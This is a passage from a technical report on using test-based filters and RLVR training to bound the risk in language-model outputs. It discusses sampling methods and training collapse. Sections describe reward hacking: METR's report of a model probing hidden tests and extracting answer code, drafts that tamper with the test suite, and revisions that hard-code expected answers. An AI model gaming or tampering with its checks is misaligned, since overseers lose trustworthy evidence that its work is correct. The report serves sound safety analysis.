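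The reasons ranged from poor style to patches that did not solve the problem or broke other code. Whether a pass counts as false therefore depends on what the programmer needs. Someone who wants working code and will tidy it up herself would count fewer passes as false than a maintainer would. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their patches after feedback, so the figure may not apply to current systems.

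### When outputs interfere with the verifier

Some programs pass because they exploit the test instead of solving the task. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task the model used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

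METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the first and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. For a programmer who filters drafts, a pass rate may likewise combine correct solutions with cheats. If she counts the cheats as correct, she will overestimate both r and the value of a pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in another OpenAI evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by learning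 how the scorer worked, and less by stealing answers.

The filter bound still covers a program that tampers with the tests if the tampering affects only that program's own result, because the program is then just another output that passes. But a draft might also alter the tests for later drafts. If the draft makes every program pass, later programs come straight from the base distribution. They are no more likely to be dangerous than ordinary drafts, but passing is no longer evidence that they work. If the draft instead makes the suite accept only one rare program, that program could become almost certain to be selected, and the pass rate the programmer measured beforehand would give no protection.

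She can reduce tampering by testing each draft in a fresh environment, keeping the tests and recorded results where the draft can't change them, and checking that the test files are still the originals. She can't be certain that these measures have stopped all tampering, so an audit should also look for it.

### Estimating false passes with an audit

The most direct way to find out how often passing programs are correct is to examine them. The programmer should first choose a standard of correctness stricter than the verifier, since rerunning the original tests would produce the same errors. This standard could be a larger set of hidden tests, a review by an experienced engineer, or both.

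She then collects passing programs under the conditions in which she intends to use the filter, with the same model, prompt, mix of requests, pass mark, number of checks and limit on attempts. If she plans to accept 1% of drafts, she needs to audit programs from that 1%, even though a looser pass mark would give her a sample much faster. She should also include requests that took many drafts, because false passes are most common among them.

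The reviewers should not know which programs came from the model. Including some programs known to be good, as METR did with human patches, shows how often reviewers reject good work, and including a few with deliberate flaws shows how often they miss bad work. The programmer should also have them review some drafts that failed the tests. METR did this for 27 tasks and found one in which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

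Suppose the pass rate is 0.05, and reviewers find that 30 of 200 passing programs are wrong. The estimated share of wrong programs is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 21%. If W is this share, the false-pass rate is

e = A W / (1 − r)

If false fails are rare, r is about 0.05 × 0.85, or 0.043, which makes e about 0.8%. On harder requests with a base success rate of 0.001, only 11% of passes would be correct at the same false-pass rate, compared with 85% in the audit. Even that figure holds only if the tests catch mistakes equally well on hard requests, so she should audit those separately.

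By the rule of three, she would need to audit 3,000 passing programs and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that at most one pass in 1,000 is wrong. Much smaller samples can still help her choose between verifiers or decide how many drafts to draw. Iyengar estimated error rates from a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 drafts per task, and used them to divide a fixed budget between drafts and checks. Across seven benchmarks, the success rate on new tasks was within 0.8 percentage points of the rate for the best division in hindsight.

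The programmer has to measure again after any change to the generator or the prompt, as with the base risk, and also after any change to the tests. If too many passes turn out to be wrong, she can add tests for the errors the reviewers found, switch to a generator that succeeds more often, or stop using the filter for the hardest requests.

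## Choosing a sampling method that preserves the bound

The 1/A limit on the probability multiplier depends on how the programmer samples outputs as well as on her tests. Two systems can use the same generator and tests, return only programs that pass, and still differ by a factor of a million in how often they return a particular rare program.

### Rejection sampling on whole outputs

Rejection sampling produces exactly the filtered distribution, and it is what the programmer has been doing so far. In full, the procedure is:

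1. Fix the generator (including the prompt and the sampling settings), the verifier and a maximum number of drafts, k.
2. Request a complete draft, without showing the model any earlier drafts or test results.
3. Run the verifier. If the draft passes, return it. If it fails, discard it and go back to step 2.
4. After k failures, return nothing and report a failure.

Abstaining in step 4 keeps the result exact, because the number of earlier failures doesn't affect which passing program she gets. If she instead falls back to a second model or a looser test suite, those outputs would come from a different distribution, so she should treat them separately.

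Abstaining changes the mix of requests that get an answer. With k = 10 samples, a request with a pass rate of 0.5 produces a program 99.9% of the time, while one with a pass rate of 0.01 does so only 10% of the time. Most of the programs will therefore come from easy requests, but the bound still holds for each request.

Small shortcuts can bias which draft gets picked. If she requests 20 drafts at once and takes whichever passes first, she favors drafts that are short or quick to test. She should wait for all 20, then take the passing draft that is earliest in the request order or pick at random among the passes. She shouldn't remove duplicates before picking at random. If all 20 drafts pass and 19 are the same program, removing duplicates raises the other program's chance of being picked from 5% to 50%.

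The drawback is that this method takes an average of 1/A drafts. She can save some of this work by abandoning a draft as soon as it can no longer pass, provided she then starts again from the beginning.

### Why blocking invalid tokens changes the result

A language model writes one token at a time, so a system can also prevent mistakes during writing. At each step, token blocking sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid output could follow it, then rescales the remaining probabilities. This method usually needs only one draft. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that OpenAI's API and open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar use it to force outputs into a required format.

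Suppose half of a model's outputs begin with B and half with C. Every output that begins with C is valid. After B, the model writes six random digits, and only 000000 is valid, so only one in a million outputs that begin with B is valid.

Filtering has a pass rate just over 0.5, so its divergence is 0.69 nats and its multiplier is 2. It returns B000000 about once in a million selections.

Token blocking allows both letters, because a valid output can follow either, and the model writes B half the time. After B, it blocks the digits 1 to 9 six times in a row, which forces six zeros. It therefore returns B000000 half the time, a million times as often as the model would write it unaided. Outputs that begin with C keep their original probability, so the divergence is 0.5 × ln(1,000,000), or 6.9 nats.

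Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give a formula for the distortion, which they call warping. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the share of next-token probability that remains unblocked at each step. Token blocking multiplies the probability of a valid output by

1 / ( s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T )

For B000000, six of the shares are 0.1, so the multiplier is a million. For an output that begins with C, every share is 1, so the multiplier is 1. Filtering multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor, 1/A. Vieira and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution is the only one over the valid outputs that preserves their relative probabilities.

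Global conditioning writes one token at a time and is still exact, because it multiplies each next token's probability by the chance that an ordinary continuation would pass. B then gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.000001 and C gets 0.5 × 1, so B appears about once in a million outputs, as it should. But computing that chance exactly means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a language model. Token blocking is local conditioning, because it considers only whether a valid continuation exists, not how likely one is.

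Local conditioning can still be a good approximation. Vieira and colleagues studied a mild constraint that allows only the standard way of splitting a text into tokens. Training data contain only this split, but models waste a little probability on others. For Llama 3.1 8B, global conditioning reduced log loss on unseen text by 1.4 bits per text, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 0.38. Local conditioning barely reduced the loss on one collection of texts but reduced it by 2.4 bits on another, where it beat global conditioning. Its distortion was small because the model rarely gave much probability to an invalid token at any one step.

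An auditor can also use the shares to measure the distortion. The average logarithm of the multiplier, taken over the outputs that token blocking returns, estimates the divergence. In the example, half of the logarithms are 13.8 and half are zero, so the average is 6.9 nats. The average of the product s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T over the same outputs estimates A. Neither average rules out an unseen output with a far larger multiplier.

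Token blocking can also fail to produce a complete output. Dang and colleagues describe a model that keeps opening brackets, each of them allowed, until it reaches its length limit. They fix this by also blocking tokens that leave no room for a valid ending. This fix guarantees a valid output, but it would still return B000000 half the time, because the six zeros fit within the limit.

### Remembering which openings fail

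Rejection sampling wastes drafts when the model repeats a mistake. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this waste without losing exactness. The method records openings that can't lead to a valid output, and before each new draft it sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. Since only failing outputs lose probability, passing outputs keep their relative probabilities.

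Suppose the first draft is B729416. The method checks which tokens could have followed B and rules out the digits 1 to 9 at once. Outputs that begin with B now have a probability of 0.05 remaining, and those that begin with C still have 0.5. The next draft therefore begins with B only 9% of the time, compared with half the time under token blocking.

Parys and colleagues tested their method on writing database queries with Llama 3.1 8B. Plain rejection sampling needed 2.06 drafts per query and theirs needed 1.11. About 58% of the queries gave the right result with either method, compared with 52.5% with token blocking. When they generated test files for an XML parser, plain rejection sampling failed to produce 100 valid files in 2,000 drafts, while their method produced them in about 440. Their method helps less when failing outputs don't share openings, for example if the rule concerns only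 the twentieth token. When the Qwen models generated test files for a database, no exact method produced 100 valid files in 2,000 drafts.

The method requires a check that works on unfinished outputs. A grammar can rule out the first half of a program, but a test suite usually can't run it. The programmer can apply the grammar while the model is writing, then run the test suite on the complete program and start a new draft if it fails, and the result is still exact.

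However, she can't read A directly from the share of these drafts that pass, because the method avoids failures it has already found. After B729416 fails, about 91% of new drafts would pass, and using that share as A would give a multiplier of only 1.1. To recover the true pass rate of 0.5, she has to multiply the share by the probability left after excluding the known failures, which is 0.55 here.

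### Backtracking

Redoing part of an output takes less computation than starting again. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use a process verifier, which checks whether an unfinished output can still become valid. In tokenwise rejection, the system redraws each token until the process verifier accepts it. If a model writes zeros and ones at random and the only valid output is a string of 20 zeros, rejection sampling on whole outputs takes an average of about 21 million token draws, and tokenwise rejection takes an average of 40.

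Both methods return the same string here because only one is valid. When several strings are valid, tokenwise rejection produces the same distorted distribution as token blocking. Botta and colleagues prove this with a milder example than B and C, in which all strings of three binary digits are equally likely and only 111 is invalid. Filtering gives each of the other seven strings a probability of 1/7. Tokenwise rejection gives 110 a probability of 1/4, twice its base probability, and leaves the other six at 1/8.

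Their backtracking method erases several tokens when the process verifier rejects an unfinished output, replaces them with the model's most probable tokens, and then continues sampling. The number of erasures is capped. On bracket sequences that a small model had previously completed wrongly, accuracy rose from 33% to 92% with up to four erasures of six tokens each. When CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking raised the share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct from 66% to 71%.

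Botta and colleagues wanted one valid output, which is an easier goal than sampling from the filtered distribution. Their method always chooses the likeliest replacement tokens, which changes the outputs' relative probabilities. It also stops checking after its last permitted erasure, so a programmer who used it would need to check the whole output at the end. Even with that check, 1/A would not limit how much the method could multiply an output's probability.

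*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that random backtracking can get as close to the filtered distribution as the user wants. The method uses estimates of the chance that an unfinished output will eventually pass. At each step it randomly stays where it is, adds a token or erases the last one. The weight for adding a token is the model's probability for that token times the estimated chance that the longer output will pass. The weight for erasing is the estimated chance that the current output will pass.

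The erasures correct for errors in the estimates. If the estimate for some opening is twice as high as it should be, the method enters that opening too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two errors cancel over a long run. Without erasures, small errors build up. Suppose a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, only outputs without c are valid, and the estimates are 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. After 100 letters, a method that never erases produces a string of all a's about 100 times as often as filtering would.

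The guarantee requires an exact check of the finished output and estimates that are always within a constant factor of the true values. The number of steps needed to complete an output then grows with the cube of its length, or with the square after a known modification. At a pass rate of 0.2, plain rejection sampling would usually take much less computation. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped at the first complete output to save time, and they note that this can bias the result.

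Any approximate method adds its own error to the filter bound. Let δ be the total variation distance from the filtered distribution, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The risk of a catastrophe is then at most

p/A + δ

If p/A is 1 in 10,000 and δ is 1%, almost all of the limit comes from the sampling error. Random backtracking makes this error easy to reduce, because lowering δ from 1% to one in a million takes only about three times as many steps.

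### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo extends N unfinished drafts, called particles, in parallel, a token or a block of text at a time. After each extension, it weights each draft by how much the extension changed its estimated chance of passing, then draws N particles at random in proportion to their weights. Promising drafts are copied and poor ones are dropped. When the drafts are finished, it returns one at random, again in proportion to the weights.

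The method can also repair token blocking if it uses the unblocked shares as weights. A particle that begins with B then keeps a tenth of its weight after each forced zero, so these particles soon disappear, provided that some particles began with C. With one particle, the method is the same as token blocking. With ten, all of them begin with B in about one run in 1,000, and the method must then return B000000. That is at least 1,000 times as often as filtering would return it.

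Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a general limit on the error. When the estimated chances of passing are perfect, the distance from the filtered distribution is at most

H √( C / N )

where H is the number of steps and C is the largest factor by which correct conditioning raises the probability of any single next step. Errors in the estimates add to it. With 100 steps and C = 2, guaranteeing an error of 1% takes 200 million particles, and each further tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many. Real errors may be far smaller than this worst case, but the 32 particles of a typical experiment come with no useful guarantee.

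Some of this weakness comes from the method itself. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with perfect estimates, the number of particles it needs grows at least with the square root of the length. One of their variants accepts or rejects each extension separately, and is exact with a single particle when the estimates are perfect. Another runs the whole method inside a rejection sampling loop. If the estimates are always within a constant factor of the truth, this variant's error shrinks exponentially as N grows.

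A method can give more accurate answers without having a smaller sampling error. Golowich and colleagues found that sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles was more accurate than best-of-32 on most of the MATH500 problems. But when they varied the estimates, accuracy was often higher where the estimated distributions were further from the correct ones. They suspect that sharper estimates remove more wrong solutions but lose some correct ones. In the comparison with best-of-32, they also returned the highest-scoring final draft, a common practice that adds graded selection.

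### Searches that use the verifier's feedback

Many coding systems show the model its failed draft and the error messages, then ask for a revision. Because the prompt has changed, the second draft comes from a different distribution than the first. The pass rate of first drafts therefore doesn't give a bound for the final program, and the programmer has to choose what a bound should refer to.

One option is to measure p and A for the exact prompt that produced the passing draft, including all the earlier failures. Drawing from that prompt until a draft passes is ordinary rejection sampling, so p/A applies. Measuring p and A this way requires rerunning the model from that prompt many times.

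It's usually more practical to treat the whole revision loop as the generator. She lets the loop finish, then runs a separate set of hidden tests whose results never go back to the model. If the program fails, she starts a new, independent loop. The pass rate is the share of finished loops whose programs pass the hidden tests, and the base risk is the risk in a finished loop's program before the hidden tests screen it.

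The loop's base risk may be much higher than that of a first draft. Suppose 1 in 10,000 first drafts hard-codes the expected test answers, but 1 in 50 revisions does so after the model has seen which tests failed. Over a first draft and four revisions, the chance that at least one draft hard-codes the answers is at most about 8%. If the loop produces a passing program 80% of the time, up to 10% of its passing programs could have hard-coded answers. If we instead filtered only first drafts, and 20% of them passed, at most 1 in 2,000 passing programs would have hard-coded answers.

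Changing the prompt between attempts is less of a problem if the changes don't depend on the results. If the programmer picks a prompt at random from a fixed list for each draft, the base distribution is the average over that list, and rejection sampling is still exact. But if she rewrites the prompt after reading each failure, she is running a revision loop herself.

Some systems also merge several attempts or summarize them as input for a new attempt. Golowich and colleagues say that their theory doesn't directly cover these operations. A programmer who uses them can still treat the whole system as the generator and filter its finished outputs.

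### How selection compounds over a long task

Tree search expands several unfinished drafts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Picking the best of four continuations at each of ten steps requires only 40 continuations, but the multiplier can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million.

A pass/fail check at every step compounds in the same way. Suppose an agent edits a program in 20 steps, and the system redraws each edit until the tests pass. If half of the proposed edits pass at each step, each check doubles the probability of the edits that pass, and a complete sequence of edits can become 2²⁰ times as likely as it would be without the checks.

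| Steps | Pass rate at each step | Average number of drafts | Multiplier for the whole sequence | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 11 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 1 million | 13.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 111 | 38,000 | 10.5 |

Whole-output rejection sampling takes a lot of compute when the multiplier is large, so heavy compute use serves as a warning. Stepwise checking removes this warning because it can reach a large multiplier with little compute. In the third row, for example, 40 short drafts are enough for a millionfold multiplier.

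How much this matters depends on whether a single step can cause the harm. If one edit can delete the customer file, only that step's multiplier applies to the risk of that edit, and the risks add up across steps as they do across separate tasks. With a base risk of one in a million at every step the agent reaches and a multiplier of at most 2 per step, the total risk over 20 steps is at most 40 in a million. The full product of the multipliers matters when the harm requires an unusual choice at every step, such as a plan to copy the customer file out in 20 small pieces.

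If only the final program has to work, the programmer can let the agent finish and test the result once. Later edits will repair some of the earlier ones that break the tests. If 30% of complete runs end with a working program, the multiplier for the whole sequence is about 3.3. She should still block any single action that would do damage immediately, and measure the generator's risk with that blocking in place.

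The table lists what an auditor would need from each method. For every method, the log should also record the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the version of the tests.

| Method | Does it give the filtered distribution? | Cost | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling on whole outputs | Exactly, if it abstains when no draft passes | 1/A drafts on average | Every draft in order, including failures and abstentions |
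| Rejection sampling that remembers failed openings | Exactly, if it rules out only openings that must fail | At most 1/A drafts on average | The same, plus the probability remaining before each draft |
| Token blocking or tokenwise rejection | No | About one draft, plus any redrawn tokens | The unblocked share of probability at each token |
| Backtracking with likeliest-token replacements | No | One draft plus a limited number of erasures | Every erasure, and a final check of the whole output |
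| Random backtracking | As closely as desired, with an exact final check and sound estimates | Grows with the square or cube of the length | The estimates, the number of steps and the stopping rule |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | More closely as N grows | N drafts developed together | N, all weights and how it chose the final draft |
| Revision loops and tree search | No, but a filter on their finished outputs is exact relative to the whole system | Varies | The full history, and hidden-test results for every finished run |

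## Training a model on pass/fail results

A filter uses an average of 1/A drafts for each program the programmer needs. She can reduce this number by training the model on its test results, so that it writes passing programs more often. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models this way, using rewards from an automatic verifier, and has become a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming. If training moved the model exactly to the filtered distribution, no output for the requests used in training would become more than 1/A times as likely as before, even without a filter. Training can reach that distribution under ideal conditions, but it can also leave the model writing the same few passing outputs almost every time.

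### What the training rewards

Suppose the model writes eight drafts for one request and two of them pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.25. Each draft's score is its result minus this average, so passing drafts get 0.75 and failing drafts get −0.25. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make drafts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, then collects new drafts from the adjusted model. Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods. A popular one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. If all eight drafts fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the request. At a pass rate of 0.001, this happens about 99% of the time.

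Many developers add the KL penalty described earlier, with strength β. The best possible distribution is then proportional to a(x) exp(v(x)/β), and its chance of passing is

m = A exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A exp(1/β) )

Each passing output becomes m/A times as likely as before, which is never more than 1/A. The ideal solution therefore stays within the filter bound at every β above zero and approaches the filtered distribution as β approaches zero. No output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely either, and this limit can be calculated without estimating the pass rate.

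The same β has very different effects on easy and hard requests.

| β | Chance of passing if A was 0.2 | Chance of passing if A was 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 5% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 96% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Dymetman therefore suggests that developers choose the pass probability they want and work out β from it:

1/β = ln( m/(1 − m) ) + ln( (1 − A)/A )

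For a 90% chance of passing, β should be 0.45 if the original pass rate was 0.5, and 0.23 if it was 0.1.

These figures are for the ideal solution, but a real model can produce only the distributions that some setting of its parameters allows, and training may not find the best of those.

### A proof that training stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training on a pass/fail reward ends at the passing distribution closest to the starting model, even without a penalty. The proof treats training as a repeated cycle of two steps:

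1. Filter the current model's outputs, which gives the closest distribution that always passes.
2. Refit the model to that filtered distribution as well as its parameters allow.

A model that can represent every distribution reaches the filtered distribution in one cycle, and further cycles change nothing. A more limited model still converges to the closest always-passing distribution it can represent if its representable distributions form an exponential family (one in which mixing the logarithms of two members' probabilities gives another member) and at least one of them always passes. The refitting must also be exact, or its errors must have a finite sum over all cycles. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions a neural network can represent do not generally form such a family, so the proof explains a tendency but does not guarantee convergence for a language model.

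Their experiments support the tendency. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned by GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. For mathematics and chemistry, these answers came from stronger models. They then tested both groups on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability.

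To find out why, they built a small task in which a network labeled pictures of handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different distributions were perfectly accurate. The KL divergence predicted how much the network forgot about an unrelated task with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 in the language models. Both figures use KL(base‖trained), the reverse of the direction this report normally uses. In the digit task, KL(trained‖base) predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

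The source of the training answers mattered more than whether they included incorrect ones. When the model trained only on its own correct answers, it behaved much as it did under GRPO. When it trained on both correct and incorrect answers from other models, it behaved like a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

These results show that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model than imitating another model does, but one result suggests that it doesn't reach the filtered distribution. In the digit task, the researchers also trained a network on labels from the filtered distribution, which is the closest perfectly accurate one. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

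### How training can collapse

Dymetman argues that a weak penalty can push a language model towards a few passing outputs. The penalized objective is the pass probability minus β times the divergence. Suppose a varied model passes 95% of the time at a divergence of 1.5 nats, while a narrow model passes 99.9% of the time at 9 nats. The narrow model's pass rate is 4.9 percentage points higher and its divergence is 7.5 nats greater, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.0065. Some researchers drop the penalty, which makes β zero.

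The filtered distribution would beat both, but a language model may be unable to represent it. To match it, the model would need to compute at each token how likely every continuation is to pass, the calculation that makes global conditioning infeasible. Memorizing one passing program is much easier because the model only has to learn a single sequence of tokens. So among models with a pass probability near 100%, the ones easiest to reach by training tend to be narrow.

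Dymetman illustrates this with a generator small enough for exact calculation. It produces sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the base generator produces one of them with probability about 0.35. The trained model is a bigram model, which generates each digit based only on the one before it. It can't use the first digit when generating the last, so it cannot represent the filtered distribution.

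As the penalty weakened, the chance of passing rose to nearly 100% and variety collapsed. Entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, was about 3.1 nats near the original model, 2.0 nats for the filtered distribution, and 0.04 nats after training with a weak penalty.

| β | Entropy (nats) | What the trained model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 in 37% of cases, with the rest spread over many sequences |
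| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 in 99.6% |

The filtered distribution gives about half of its probability to the six passing sequences that the trained model had stopped producing. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 therefore had a total base probability of about 0.18, so training made 000 at least 5.6 times as likely, whereas a filter would have made it 2.9 times as likely. Eight randomly generated base models all showed the same pattern.

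### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The proof can hold even if the model collapses, because the closest always-passing distribution that the model can represent may itself be narrow. In the example, a bigram model can always pass only if each middle digit follows just one first digit, so it can write at most three different sequences. Even a perfect training method would lose at least six of the nine passing sequences.

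But that doesn't explain why the model ended up with only one sequence. A bigram model can write 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions and nothing else. Such a model would always pass and would be closer to the original than one that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the penalized objective. The last stage of the collapse must therefore come from the path training took.

Dymetman found the same problem with a larger model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly. It still collapsed when trained from the base model with a weak penalty, but starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

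A smaller example shows how the path can cause this. Suppose a model can write only three programs and has a separate adjustable score for each. It writes the two passing programs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the failing one with probability 0.6. Filtering would return the passing programs 75% and 25% of the time. Policy-gradient training without a penalty changes each score in proportion to how often the model writes that program, so the more common passing program's score at first rises three times as fast as the other's, and its lead grows. If we follow the exact gradient in very small steps, by the time the model passes 99% of the time, it writes the more common passing program 95% of the time and the rarer one 4%. With further training, the rarer program's share shrinks towards zero.

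This model can represent every distribution over its three programs, so it meets the proof's condition on the model. It violates the condition on refitting, because each small step goes only part of the way to the filtered distribution and the shortfalls shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. To rely on the proof, a developer would need to know both what the model can represent and how completely each update fits the filtered outputs. Real language models share parameters between outputs, so neither toy example predicts how quickly they will collapse.

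### Training towards the filtered distribution

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) presents another approach, a training method that makes the filtered distribution, f, the explicit target. KL(model‖f) is useless as a training objective because it is infinite if the model can write a failing program. KL(f‖model) is finite for an ordinary language model, and it becomes large when the model assigns little probability to programs that f includes.

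The α-divergences are a family of measures that connect the two. When α is near 0, the measure behaves like KL(f‖model), and when α is near 1, it behaves like KL(model‖f). If the model passes with probability m, and b₁ is its distribution over passing outputs, the divergence from f is

(1 − mᵅ) / ( α(1 − α) ) + mᵅ D(b₁, f)

The first term penalizes failures, and the second penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of passing outputs. For a model that fails 10% of the time, the first term is 0.14 when α is 0.25 and 100 when α is 0.999. When α is high, the total penalty therefore depends almost entirely on how often the model fails.

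In practice, the method gives each passing output x a reward that depends on

( f(x) / b(x) )^(1 − α)

where b(x) is the probability that the model currently gives it. Suppose the model has come to write a passing program at one hundredth of its probability under f. With α at 0.25, that program would earn about 32 times as much as one at the right probability, although the researchers cap the factor at 11 to keep training stable. With α at 0.999, it would earn only 0.5% more, and the method is close to ordinary policy-gradient training. Calculating f(x) requires the pass rate of each request. The researchers estimated it from four drafts during training, and using 128 drafts in advance gave no clear improvement.

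They tested the method on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This suits the question because a wrong proof is very unlikely to pass by luck, and a hard theorem may need an unusual approach. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 10,000 solvable problems, then tested it on 200 others with 256 attempts each. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes, so pass@256 is also how often a filter limited to 256 attempts would return a proof.

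| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Filtered target, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Filtered target, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Filtered target, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty raised the success rate of single attempts but solved fewer problems overall, and the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts. On one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. The lower values of α preserved more variety in both the proofs' steps and the earlier theorems they used.

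The differences at 256 attempts are small. Of the 200 test problems, the base model solved 173, the GRPO model solved 162 and the α = 0.25 model solved 177. The evidence that GRPO lost some of the base model's solutions is stronger than the evidence that α = 0.25 added any. Kruszewski and colleagues note that they tested only one task and one base model.

None of these models reached the filtered distribution, which would pass every time on any problem the base model can solve. The model with the best pass@1 still failed more than a quarter of the time. A programmer who needs every proof to pass must therefore keep using the checker after training, and then both pass@256 and the cost of each attempt matter.

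Average pass@1 can rise while a model becomes much less likely to solve hard problems. Suppose a model has a 50% pass rate on one problem and 2% on another. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training changes the rates to 95% and 0.05%, average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but the chance of solving the harder problem in 256 attempts falls to 12%.

### Does training go beyond the base model?

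The same crossing of pass@k curves started a wider debate about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already find.

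Kruszewski and colleagues examined 16 proofs of one problem from each of several models and similarly found that the trained models' proofs were already fairly probable under the base model. One problem is little evidence, but the result fits their account of RLVR as an approximate and uneven filter.

Wen and colleagues (2025) questioned the measure that Yue and colleagues used, because a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by a language model, and reported that the trained model then kept its advantage at large k. This criticism applies much less to the Lean results, where the base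 model also overtook GRPO, because a lucky guess doesn't produce a valid proof.

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, reported that longer training on more varied tasks extended what a small model could do, including on some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The researchers used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a more recent version of the model being trained. After each replacement, the penalty measures divergence from a model that training has already changed, so increases in an output's probability can compound from one replacement to the next.

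Whether a solution counts as new also depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A language model usually gives every text some probability, including every possible solution. If the base model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts, 256 attempts would find one only about 0.03% of the time, and a researcher would probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem. The debate is about how far training can raise the probability of very rare solutions.

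Both answers are a problem for anyone relying on the filter bound. If training only reweights what the base model can already do, their evidence about the base model is still somewhat informative, but the reweighting may be far more uneven than a filter's. If training makes one-in-a-million solutions common, it could also make one-in-a-million harms common, so they have to measure the risk again.

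### Training on filtered samples

A simpler method, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, is to collect drafts from the original model, discard the failures and train the model to reproduce the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this minimizes KL(f‖model), the same objective as their method with α at 0. With unlimited samples, a sufficiently flexible model and perfect training, the trained model would match the filtered distribution.

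A model trained on a limited collection of passing drafts can memorize them, and it gets no direct evidence about passing programs that aren't in the collection. A program that makes up 1 in 10,000 passing drafts will probably be missing from a collection of 1,000.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to safety in *THINKSAFE*. They had reasoning models answer both harmful and harmless requests, used a separate pass/fail guard model to remove unsafe answers, and trained the original models on what remained. For harmless requests, the training target was the filtered distribution. They point out that filtering changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − A, where A is the fraction of answers the guard accepts. If the guard accepts 98% of a model's ordinary answers, filtering can change their accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

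Few answers to harmful requests passed, because the models often complied. Lee and colleagues therefore told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse, then removed this instruction for training. This produced more passing answers but also changed their relative frequencies. Let w(x) be the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of answer x, and let V be the variance of w divided by its squared mean, both taken over the passing answers the model gives without the instruction. The change in frequencies adds at most ln(1 + V) to the divergence.

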